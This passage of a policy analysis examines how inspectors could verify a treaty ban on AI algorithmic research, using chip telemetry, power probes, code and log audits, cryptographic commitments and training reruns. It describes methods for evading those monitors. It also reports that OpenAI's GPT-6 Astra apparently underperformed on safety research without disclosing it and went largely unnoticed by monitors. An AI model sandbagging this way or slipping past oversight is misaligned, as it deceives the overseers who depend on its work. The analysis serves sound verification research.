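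The research group Epoch AI pointed to American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, and both inputs had equal weight, progress could never run more than about six times as fast as today, no matter how many AIs did the research. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling. Factory statistics reflect what happens when a firm hires more workers, but AIs doing research could also become smarter and think faster. Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. And over the past ten years, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer experiments near the frontier. Davidson argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if those experiments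 were the bottleneck, but it did not.

The last argument is the best because it uses evidence about AI itself, but it does not rule out a bottleneck, since companies also hired many more researchers during those years. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at about 30 times today's speed or higher. Davidson calls the work a rough research note and tentatively gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

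The dispute matters less for a ban than for the companies, because both sides assume a laboratory whose largest models keep growing. The draft agreement caps runs at 10^24 FLOP. An experiment at one percent of that size takes 10^22 FLOP, or 18 days on 16 chips, and one at a thousandth takes less than two days. A small group trying to improve on the best legal model could therefore run plenty of experiments near the legal frontier, even if Whitfill and Wu's second model is right. Computing power would again be scarce for anyone trying to beat the models that existed before the ban. By Barnett's comparison, frontier models in 2025 took 10 to 100 times 10^24 FLOP, so experiments at one percent of their size would occupy the same 16 chips for between six months and five years.

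### How a chip's activity gives training away

For clusters above the limit, inspectors would have access to the chips and would need to know what they were doing. Training has a physical pattern that inference lacks. In each training step, the model processes some data and makes predictions. The program then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the errors, which takes about twice as much computation as making the predictions. Finally, the optimiser adjusts the parameters. This last stage mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip does less arithmetic and its power draw briefly drops. Inference consists only of the first stage. When training runs on several chips, they also exchange parameters and updates at every step, which produces a regular pattern of network traffic.

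*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report: power draw, temperature, how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, two clock speeds, and data flowing in and out. The readings reveal nothing about the model, its code or its data, and collecting them once a second does not noticeably slow the chip. Rahman and Tajdari recorded about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip, from laptop hardware to NVIDIA's B200. Some runs trained models, some ran finished models, and the rest did unrelated work such as scientific simulation, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a classifier in which 400 decision trees vote on how to label each stretch of readings.

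The classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training 98.2 percent of the time. It missed about 1 percent of training and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work. When Rahman and Tajdari left one type of chip out of the classifier's training data and tested on that type, accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99 percent, so inspectors would not have to retrain the classifier for every new type of chip.

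The researchers also tried to evade the classifier by disguising training. Over five rounds, they developed 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. They tested each family on a classifier trained on all the others, to simulate a disguise that inspectors had never seen. Average accuracy was 92 percent. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent against the most difficult disguises, which they designed with full knowledge of how an earlier classifier worked. Disguised training was much easier to detect when it was spread over several chips, at 99.6 percent or better, because the traffic between chips also had to be hidden.

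The classifier is weakest on single chips, where a good deal of algorithmic research can take place. At 40 percent of its rated speed, one H100 performs 10^21 operations in 29 days, enough for the published experiments behind half of Barnett's innovations. Rahman and Tajdari call the single-chip case much less important, which is right for a frontier training run that needs thousands of chips but wrong for research.

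False alarms are another problem. If the 3 percent rate applied to every 30 seconds of readings and the errors fell at random, a chip that never did any training would set off 88 alarms a day. Real errors probably cluster around particular programs, and inspectors could wait for several suspicious readings in a row. Even so, accuracy in a balanced test is a poor guide to how many alarms a large data centre would produce in a week.

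### Measuring from outside the chip

All these results assume that the readings are genuine, but a data centre's operator controls the software that reports them and could invent readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that a working system needs protected hardware to take the readings, a digital signature on everything it sends, and a guarantee that nobody has replaced the monitoring program, though they do not claim that such a system exists.

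An inspector's own instrument avoids part of this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and sampled the current ten million times a second. A classifier could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work from five seconds of recording with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by between 28 and 69 percent. A classifier that had not been trained on the disguise still detected three of them at least 99 percent of the time. It missed the fourth more often until the researchers added a rule that checks for the dip in power during the optimiser's stage. The probe needs access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence on site, and Gargiulo and Kulp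 tested only one chip.

Meters that measure a whole rack or building would be easier to install and protect, but they provide less information. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) assumes about ten readings a second, too few to pick up the fine detail that a probe records at the chip. The main remaining sign is the steady rhythm of training steps.

Inspectors could also try to check an operator's declared work against its energy use, by converting the total energy into operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* why this gives a poor estimate. Power draw equals the energy per operation times the number of operations per second, plus overhead such as cooling. The operator can change the energy per operation by choosing different number formats, clock speeds or even data, so the same energy use is consistent with very different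 amounts of work.

The three researchers used measurements on NVIDIA's A100 chip to calculate the largest amount of hidden computation that a power record could not rule out. In the worst case, it was 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. It fell to 5.9 percent if inspectors could rerun the declared work under the same conditions and had several other advantages.

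That is a large improvement and might be good enough to rule out a big secret training run, but it is much too coarse to detect experiments. If the same percentage held for a data centre with 10,000 H100s, the 5.9 percent error would equal the full capacity of 590 chips, which could perform 5 × 10^22 operations a day. An operator could hide the published experiments for most of Barnett's innovations within a single day's margin of error.

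In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose combining such sensors with security features inside chips and network taps, which copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared job. A tap could reveal much more than a power meter, including the code itself. But they limit their plan to uses of thousands of chips for several months, and say that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against attack. Even 1,000 H100s running for two months at 40 percent of rated speed perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, 2,000 times the 10^21 that was enough for half of the innovations. A system designed to detect runs of that size could therefore miss nearly all algorithmic research, even if it worked perfectly.

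### Permitted and forbidden experiments look alike

A current probe can distinguish training from inference because they are physically different activities, but a permitted experiment and a forbidden one may differ only in a few lines of code. Suppose a researcher trains the same small model twice, once with an approved optimiser and once with a new one. Both runs make predictions, work backwards through the network and update the parameters. The new optimiser may use a little more memory or produce a slightly different dip in power, but a harmless change in the model's size may do the same. The power record doesn't show which program learned faster, which is the difference that makes the second run a violation.

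A classifier that looked for training would wrongly flag an interpretability researcher who trains small networks all day for a lawful purpose, and it would miss someone working on faster inference who never trains anything. The nine innovations that used negligible computation would also be hard to catch this way, because a short test on many chips resembles ordinary debugging.

Scher suggests that classifiers could use information beyond the physical signals, such as which organisation is using the chips. An inspector might reasonably take more interest in a hundred short training runs at a former AI laboratory than at a hospital. But Scher accepts that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be hard to enforce by classifying what chips do. The exception is a rule that forbids all new training on certain machines. Checking that rule requires only the distinction tested in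 the experiments above, but the rule would also stop much legitimate work.

Another approach is to check whether a chip is doing what its operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one H200 drew while idle or running a small language model. Kimpson used only those recordings, which included no training, to build a detector that flagged anything different from the declared work. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared inference in the main test, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

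As with the list of approved techniques, inspectors do not have to recognise every forbidden activity. But an alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's detector reacted as strongly to ordinary non-AI programs as to training, so inspectors would have to follow up each alarm, as nuclear inspectors do with anomalies. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. That rate is based on a single alarm on a single chip and could be far off, but it gives a sense of how much the method would have to improve. The detector can also fail silently if the operator contaminates the original recordings, so inspectors have to supervise those recordings and regularly test the detector with work they know to be forbidden.

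Declarations suit a data centre that runs a few finished models for customers, but they work poorly for research, because a researcher changes the program several times a day and each change could look like undeclared work. A laboratory would need either constant new recordings or a declaration so broad that it also covered the forbidden experiment.

The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the two could become harder to tell apart as their computations grow more alike, and models can also become more capable by doing more computation when they answer a question. Inspectors could not tell a harmless long answer from a dangerous one by its power draw, so they would need to know what the model was writing.

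If inspectors cannot resolve their doubts about a set of chips, they can have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the reliable last resort for monitored facilities, and note that it still works as violations come to require less computation, because inspectors already control each chip. If inspectors did this often, they would in effect ban all computing at any site whose work is hard to explain, even though the ban is meant to cover only some experiments.

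### When AI systems do the research

So far the chips have run experiments that people designed, but they can also run AI systems that think of the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. AI companies are trying to automate this work, and Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. Research would then leave traces in the inference that the classifiers described above label as harmless.

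Inspectors could respond by monitoring what AI systems read and write. An automated classifier would check users' requests, the model's answers and its use of other software for signs of restricted research. Many AI companies already screen for prohibited uses this way. Scher thinks that adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy, but that proving to an outside inspector that the screening covers everything would be very hard. A company could show the inspector a classifier that works well while running another copy of the model without it.

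Content monitoring addresses the weakness of power measurements because it can distinguish a plan to test a new optimiser from a request for a recipe. The ban's vague boundary is still a problem. Millions of programmers ask AI systems for help with machine learning, and a request to make a medical model train faster could serve either permitted or banned research. People or AI systems could also disguise what they were doing, much as users already get around safety filters. However, Scher points out that intensive surveillance of AI systems meets fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of human researchers.

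A stricter measure would allow chips to run only certain models. The verification body could publish a list of forbidden models, set a maximum size, or approve models one at a time. Scher leans towards individual approval, because nobody can reliably show that a model is incapable of restricted research. Developers might remove the relevant knowledge from a model, train it to refuse such requests, or test whether it can do the research, but each method has known weaknesses. The chip would also have to prove which model it was running. The closest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record.

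Keeping models that can do AI research off the approved list could be very unpopular. The draft agreement lets companies keep serving their existing models. If some of those can do AI research, the verification body would have to either withdraw products that many people use or approve them and rely on content monitoring to prevent misuse. Delaying an agreement makes this choice harder, because each new generation of models is likely to be better at research.

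Both measures work only on chips that inspectors know about. Scher warns that a secret data centre where AI did the research would need hardly any experts. It would need a copy of a capable model, but Scher doubts that company security could stop a well-resourced state from stealing one, and anyone can download a model that has been released openly.

How much such a project could achieve depends partly on the unresolved dispute about computing power. Davidson's ceiling applies to a laboratory that could add unlimited AI labour to a fixed set of chips. In a hidden cluster, the AI researchers run on the same chips as their experiments, so adding labour leaves less computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing power for experiments and for inference as distinct needs, and a shortage of either can hold research back. If 16 H100s spent half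 their time running AI researchers, an experiment of 10^22 FLOP would take 37 days instead of 18. Sixteen chips would hardly allow an explosion of discoveries, but they could support a steady programme of small tests, and a secret data centre with a few hundred chips could do much more.

A state could copy an AI researcher as often as its chips allowed, and smaller models can run even on consumer hardware.

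## Auditing code, training logs and research records

If inspectors cannot identify an optimiser from a chip's power draw, they can look for it in the code. An agreement could require a declared laboratory to show them its code, the history of every change, the settings and results of each run, and the notes staff write to one another. Scher expects even illicit research to leave written records, because research is difficult and people do it better when they record their ideas and experiments.

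Suppose a declared laboratory wants to train a medical model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP. At that size, the draft agreement's list of approved techniques applies, so inspectors check the code first.

### An unexplained change to an optimiser

The inspectors ask for the code repository with its full history, the configuration file for the planned run, and the log of every experiment since the ban began. The configuration file lists AdamW, an old and very common optimiser that would surely be on the approved list. But an engineer can type any name into a configuration file, so the inspectors compare the optimiser's code with a reference copy.

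AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter θ. One of them, m, averages the recent gradients, which measure how the model's error changes as θ changes. The other, v, averages the squares of those gradients. Apart from a correction that matters only early in training, each step replaces θ with

θ − η[m / (√v + ε) + λθ]

where η sets the size of the step, λ pulls the parameter gently towards zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The laboratory's version does all this and then multiplies the bracket by an extra factor, which differs from layer to layer. An engineer added the factor in March with the comment "fix instability".

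Inspectors could find this change without reading every line of code. They would run the reference program and the laboratory's program for one training step, starting from the same parameters and data, and compare the results. Two unmodified copies of AdamW should agree to within rounding error. A single step doesn't show which version learns faster, so the test avoids repeating the forbidden experiment. It also works if the engineer hid the factor outside the optimiser file, because it compares the whole step.

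A mismatch is enough to stop the run because the technique is not on the list, but the inspectors still have to rule out several innocent explanations before concluding that anyone did banned research.

| Explanation | Records that support it | Records that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The change repaired a fault | Crashed runs before March, then one or two successful reruns | No crashes, but many runs that compare final results |
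| It arrived with an update to outside software | The same lines in the public version | Lines that exist only in the laboratory's copy |
| It is an old, published method | A paper or public code from before the ban | A formula that matches nothing published |
| The laboratory already used it before the ban | The dated record of methods it deposited at the start | A deposit that contains plain AdamW |

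The third explanation is quite plausible here. LAMB, an optimiser published in 2019, also rescales the updates layer by layer.

The experiment log is probably the best evidence of whether an engineer was repairing a fault or developing a better optimiser. To repair a fault, an engineer reruns the job that crashed. Testing a new optimiser takes many more runs, because the engineer trains the same small model with the old and new versions, tries several step sizes for each to make the comparison fair, and repeats this on larger models to see whether the gain survives. Comparing two optimisers at four step sizes and three model sizes takes 24 runs, which would be very hard to explain as a repair.

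The inspectors then separately question the engineer and the colleague who approved the change, and compare their answers with the log. If the factor is LAMB's, the laboratory can restore plain AdamW and start training, or apply to have LAMB listed. If the 24 runs are in the log but not in the register of research plans, the inspectors refuse approval, seal a copy of the records and refer the case to the verification body's research division. Refusing approval delays an innocent laboratory by a few weeks. Accusing a government of tolerating banned research is much more serious, so inspectors should do so only if the register, the log and the interviews all support the accusation.

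### Reconciling the log with the chips

The main difficulty with any audit of records is knowing whether they are complete. A laboratory that expected an audit would leave the 24 runs out of the log. It could do the work in a second repository and copy only the finished lines of code into the one it shows to inspectors.

One check, proposed in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), is for cloud companies to report how much computing power each customer uses. For each job, the company multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the fraction of that speed reached and the number of seconds the chips were active. It then adds up the jobs and checks the total against the chip-hours on the customer's bill.

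Inspectors could do similar sums for the laboratory. If it has 1,000 H100s, it has 720,000 chip-hours to account for in a 30-day month.

| Entry in the log | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Serving existing models to customers | 490,000 |
| The approved medical training run | 140,000 |
| Registered research | 40,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | 26,000 |
| Total logged | 696,000 |
| Unexplained | 24,000 |

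The missing chip-hours are 3 percent of the month's total, a gap small enough to be mistaken for careless record-keeping. At 40 percent of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the missing hours could have supplied 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 34 times the 10^21 FLOP that was enough for the published experiments behind half of Barnett's innovations. An experiment of 10^21 FLOP takes about 700 chip-hours, or a thousandth of the month's total, so inspectors could rule out even one such experiment only if the records were accurate to within that amount.

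Accounts that balance can also be false. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer who declares 80 percent inference and 20 percent training while the whole data centre is training one large model. Someone hiding a small experiment would have to misreport much less, since relabelling about 0.14 percent of the hours spent on customers would cover those 700 chip-hours.

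Inspectors therefore need to know how long each declared job should have taken, but the computation used by an honestly declared job can vary widely. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP that used 1.5 × 10^25 for this reason. If a developer claimed the same overhead for the medical run without needing it, a third of the run's 140,000 chip-hours would be free for other work. Inspectors could determine whether the overhead was real by reading the code and timing a short stretch of the run. But Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's best achievable speed as an open research problem.

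Cloud companies make this kind of accounting easier because they charge by the hour and so have their own reason to record usage. A laboratory with its own data centre has no outside company keeping such records. Customers can also spread their work over several providers, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that providers would have to share information. It proposes reports to the US government twice a year, so a two-day experiment could end months before the next report.

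Chip-hour accounts are much better at exposing large violations than small ones. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 700,000 chip-hours, almost all of this laboratory's chip-hours for the month.

### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

Even honest logs lose their value if the laboratory can edit them after learning what the inspectors suspect. Cryptographic hashing can prevent this. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits. Changing one character of the file changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. Giving inspectors a log's hash therefore commits the laboratory to the log's current contents without revealing them.

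Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed a system of this kind for North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a full list of sites at the start of negotiations, but North Korea had reason to refuse because the list would also be a list of targets. Under their scheme, North Korea would write the complete list, hand over a single hash of it, and reveal the sites one by one as talks progressed.

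The entries form a Merkle tree, so North Korea can disclose each one separately. A program hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains at the top. To prove that a site was in the original list, North Korea reveals the entry and the few hashes that connect it to the top. Each entry also contains two random numbers. One comes from North Korea and stops the Americans from guessing an entry and checking the guess against its hash. The other comes from the inspectors and shows that North Korea made the entry after receiving that number.

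To make the declaration complete, the scheme covers the whole map. Philippe and colleagues divide North Korea into 151,200 grid points and give each one an entry in the tree, including the great majority with nothing to declare. If American intelligence suspects a site, it names the coordinates and North Korea must open that entry. If the entry declares nothing there, a special inspection follows. North Korea therefore has to decide what to hide before it knows which entries it will have to open.

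A laboratory has no list of all possible experiments, but it has a fixed number of chips and hours. It could therefore give every chip-hour a place in the tree, recording the job that ran and a hash of the code. The 720,000 chip-hours in the example would fit in a tree with 20 levels. If a power sensor suggested that chip 417 was training at three in the morning on 12 March, inspectors could ask for that one entry. If the entry recorded customer service, the laboratory would have to explain a false statement that it had signed and could not replace.

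The false entry would go unnoticed without the sensor or some other outside clue, because the tree does not ensure that entries are true. Philippe and colleagues also suggest signing a new commitment each period that includes a hash of the previous one, which ties the declaring party to its whole history. Scher mentions the same idea as a possible ledger for laboratories' code. Arms-control researchers have kept developing it. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, proposes protected declarations for showing that missile silos are empty, and Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a digital "passport" for each warhead.

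Chips could also keep records that the developer does not write. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposes that software built into each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the developer must produce a transcript that explains each fingerprint. A fingerprint that no transcript explains reveals a run that the developer left out.

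Random sampling is more likely to catch big runs than small ones. Suppose each of 1,000 chips saves one fingerprint a day at a random moment, and inspectors read the logs of 5 percent of the chips. A run that occupies all the chips for a month would appear in every log. An experiment on 16 chips for two hours would have about a 6 percent chance of appearing in at least one of the logs the inspectors read. Shavit accepts that the system cannot cover small-scale training, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

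Staff can work on other machines or on paper. Scher suggests monitoring software on work devices and, for the highest-risk researchers, secure rooms where personal devices are not allowed. A cheaper measure is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no restricted research is under way. American company executives already certify financial reports under threat of criminal penalties. Scher thinks such statements would do little against a highly competent violator, but they would make more people personally responsible for a false record.

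### Re-running part of a training run

A laboratory could also train the approved model with its secret optimiser but record plain AdamW from the first day, and every hash would match. Inspectors can catch this by repeating part of the training. Developers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at intervals during a run. The inspectors load one checkpoint, train on the declared data with the declared code, and see whether they arrive at the next. If the laboratory used another optimiser, the inspectors' parameters should differ from those in the next checkpoint.

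Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, combined this test with others that need less computation. They wanted a developer to be able to prove which data had produced a model. Re-running all the training would be impractical, because a government would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. The researchers therefore looked for signs that inspectors could use to choose which segments to repeat.

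One sign comes from memorisation. A model that has just trained on a passage predicts it slightly better than comparable text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues measure the advantage as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where loss is the model's prediction error. If the developer's account is true, M should jump at the checkpoint just after the model trained on d. They tested this mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The pattern exposed invented checkpoints, and transcripts that spliced two training runs together. Checking 1 percent of the data in each segment cost about 1.3 percent as much as the original training, not counting any segments that the inspectors re-ran.

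They also prevent a developer from searching for a convenient false training history. A hash of the whole dataset determines both the model's random starting point and the order of the data, so altering a single item changes the entire training run.

For verifying a ban on research, the protocol's main weakness is that its memorisation tests check only the training data. A laboratory could probably pass them by submitting the true data and a false description of its optimiser, so inspectors would depend on re-running segments of the training. The protocol also misses modest amounts of extra data confined to a few segments, and it does not cover reinforcement learning, because nobody knows the data in advance. The developer also has to show the verifier its data, code and parameters. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors re-run work in a data centre that all parties trust, which they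 call a tall order.

A later system, described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), keeps much denser records. It logs every update to the model in a signed chain, with a compact fingerprint of the parameters before and after. It also replays a random 1 percent of the updates to check that each follows from the declared program. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19 percent longer with the system. The system reliably detected added data, which the statistical tests of Choi and colleagues often missed.

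This suits the optimiser example well. Inspectors could approve the training program once, then use the chain to check whether the laboratory used it for the whole run. If each update has an independent 1 percent chance of being replayed, a laboratory that alters ten updates has about a 90 percent chance of escaping detection, but one that alters 500 has less than a 1 percent chance. The laboratory would have to use a better optimiser for thousands of updates to gain much from it.

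Liu and Sharma built the system to make published research more trustworthy. The program that signs the records runs in disguised form on the trainer's own machine, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour or extract its code. A treaty could not easily rely on that assumption, because a state's hackers might be able to do both. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, would remove much of the need for trust. But Liu and Sharma consider them usually too slow, and cite a system that needs up to a second per update for a model of only 10 million parameters.

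Reruns are also hard to check because even an honest rerun on different hardware often gives slightly different numbers, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains. Computers round after each operation, so the order of addition matters. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million from 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. Chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips group them differently. Inspectors can allow a margin of error, as Choi and colleagues do, but a cheat can exploit that margin.

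In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s for about a month. They used the company's software, which performs every operation in a fixed order on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. Anyone can now repeat any step of that run on a single consumer machine and compare the result bit for bit, without allowing a margin of error. Training cost about five times as much as it would have with standard software. A company training a permitted medical model would strongly object to that cost, but people who want AI development to slow down might mind it less.

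Both systems must be in place before training begins, and they can verify only the runs that the laboratory chooses to record. Neither would reveal the 24 small experiments, but both could still stop the laboratory from using what it learned from them in a large declared run.

### AI reviewers that report only findings

Reading all this material would take many inspectors, and all of them would learn the laboratory's trade secrets. Under the draft agreement, some would come from a rival country, and any who understood the new optimiser well enough to judge that it broke the ban could also pass it on to developers at home.

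Scher therefore proposes that an AI system read all the code, experiment logs and research documents inside the laboratory, and pass on only findings relevant to compliance. It might report that a file implements a new training algorithm, without describing the algorithm. Human inspectors would see the file only if the finding justified it.

How well this protects a laboratory's secrets depends on what the reviewer may send out. If it can return only one of four fixed codes for each file, it reveals at most two bits about that file. If inspectors can ask it anything, they could extract the whole design through a series of innocent-looking questions. A rival's spies would learn where to look just from a finding that the laboratory has an unlisted optimiser.

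Scher sees two difficulties for an outside inspector, who has to know that the review takes place every time and that it covers the real code. It would help if the reviewer signed a hash of the code it read and inspectors required the same hash in the record of the training run. This check would still miss code that is never used in a declared run.

The AI reviewer must also be skilled enough to recognise a disguised method, resist text in the code meant to manipulate it, and not sabotage the work. The American and Chinese governments would have to agree on which AI to use. An American laboratory would not want a Chinese model reading its code, and China would have little reason to trust a review by the laboratory's own model.

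TASTE, which Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, tests AI models' skill at choosing the better of two proposals for safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels on 60 percent of 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. Humans would agree on an estimated 77 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

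These results count against any rule that requires a forecast. Deciding whether an idea would "significantly" raise capabilities is close to what TASTE measures, so an AI reviewer's opinion on it should carry little weight. The human figure is not very reassuring either. But comparing the laboratory's optimiser with a reference copy doesn't require judging which is better, and a model that judges research proposals poorly may still do it well. The approved list is therefore a much better basis for automated review than terms like "significantly" in Article VIII.

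OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, which raises doubts about models' effort as well as their skill. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the instructions described the work as safety research, and about 16 percent when they described it as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks but did not find the exact cause.

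The figures do not carry over to treaty verification, because reviewing code is a different job from doing research and an earlier OpenAI model showed essentially no gap. The problem they expose still applies, because a model might pass a neutral test of code review and then do worse when the context showed that its findings could close a laboratory or send someone to prison. Testers who measured only the model's skill would not notice this drop in performance.

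Inspectors could guard against this by planting known violations among the real files. If the reviewer caught all of 100 planted violations, inspectors could be about 95 percent confident that it missed fewer than 3 percent of violations like those. The planted violations would have to look real, and a reviewer that caught familiar tricks could still miss a new one. Using several models from different developers would also help, provided that they did not tend to miss the same violations.

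False alarms would expose some of a laboratory's secrets to human inspectors. If a large laboratory made 2,000 code changes a day and the reviewer wrongly flagged 1 percent, inspectors would have to examine 20 permitted changes every day, and would soon have read much of the laboratory's best code.

### Inspectors who stay

Someone has to plant the test cases, follow up the alarms and notice when a team never appears in the records, which would be hard to do in two visits a year. According to Scher, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They watch daily operations and check that their plant follows the rules.

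Scher proposes similar auditors for selected AI organisations. A resident auditor could ask about a change to an optimiser on the day an engineer makes it, while people still remember the reason. The auditor may also hear about unlisted repositories in casual conversation with staff. Scher considers it easier and more acceptable for laboratories to keep records and produce them on request, but thinks this gives weaker evidence.

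Nuclear inspection is only partly comparable. A resident inspector's mandate covers a single power plant, and the reactor stays there. Staff at an AI laboratory could do banned research elsewhere, on rented computers. An auditor would also need enough expertise to recognise that research in code that changes all day, and most people with that expertise work for the companies concerned.

AI companies have begun to give outsiders access to their internal systems, though not to verify a research ban. In early 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of AI agents inside these companies acting against their developers' intentions. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They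 could withhold information from publication, but METR stated whether anything withheld had mattered to its conclusions. Inspectors verifying a research ban could work the same way, examining confidential material and stating whether anything left out of their public reports had affected their findings.

That autumn Anthropic went further and began hosting embedded evaluators with what Amodei calls "employee-like" access. Amodei has outlined a law that would require such evaluators, separately from the speed limits. Their access would be very useful for auditing a research ban, since an ordinary engineer can often search the code and see which experiments are running. But no ban exists, so the evaluators have no forbidden methods to look for. They are also there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a treaty inspector would need a right of access that the host could not withdraw. METR has since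 assessed how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, which is closer to the subject of a ban, but the research it assessed was lawful.

AI companies have also promised to hire outside auditors for a different job, monitoring model safety. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire one each by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is to publish a timetable for technical safety controls and form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

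These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments concern model safety, so a company could meet all of them while making its training methods as efficient as it liked. To audit a research ban, the same auditors would need a list of approved methods and the right to choose which code, logs and chip records to examine.

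## Inferring hidden efficiency gains from what a model can do

A laboratory could omit a banned training method from every record it shows auditors, but the method would still affect the finished model. If a model performs much better than its declared computation would normally allow, inspectors have reason to ask why. They can check this without reading the laboratory's code, but they need a good estimate of how well the model should perform.

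### From a test score to a ratio

The verification body first chooses a reference training program with fixed data and settings. It uses this program to train a series of models of increasing size, gives each model the same secret test, and plots the scores against the computation used. It then keeps this curve fixed so that later improvements don't change the standard of comparison.

Inspectors give the suspect model the same test under the same conditions. They find the point on the curve with the same score s, read off the computation C_ref(s) that the reference methods would have needed to reach it, and divide by the amount the laboratory declared:

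R = C_ref(s) / C_declared

The numerator is the model's effective compute.

Suppose a laboratory declares a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft agreement's limit, and the model scores as well as a reference model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The ratio of reference compute to declared compute is 3, which is about a year of algorithmic progress at the historical rate that Scher and colleagues assume.

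Now suppose the curve is too high by a factor of two, so the reference methods would have needed only 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose also that the laboratory used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice what it declared. Either error alone halves the ratio, and both together bring it below one.

| | Declaration correct | Laboratory used twice what it declared |
|---|---|---|
| Curve correct | 3 | 1.5 |
| Reference methods need half as much as the curve indicates | 1.5 | 0.75 |

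In the last case, the model is less efficient than the reference models, so there is no hidden method to find, but the laboratory may still have broken the limit on training runs. If undeclared computation explains the whole ratio, the laboratory has breached the agreement either way, unless it honestly left recalculated results out of its total. If there was a breach, inspectors would only need to find out which article applies.

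An estimate of computation based on a test score can easily be off by a factor of two. Suppose, for illustration, that the score rises by ten points each time computation increases tenfold. A threefold gain in efficiency would then raise the score by less than five points, and an error of three points would change the estimated computation by a factor of two. Real scores are no more precise than that. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number, Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. At ten points per tenfold increase, that range would cover nearly a fivefold difference in computation.

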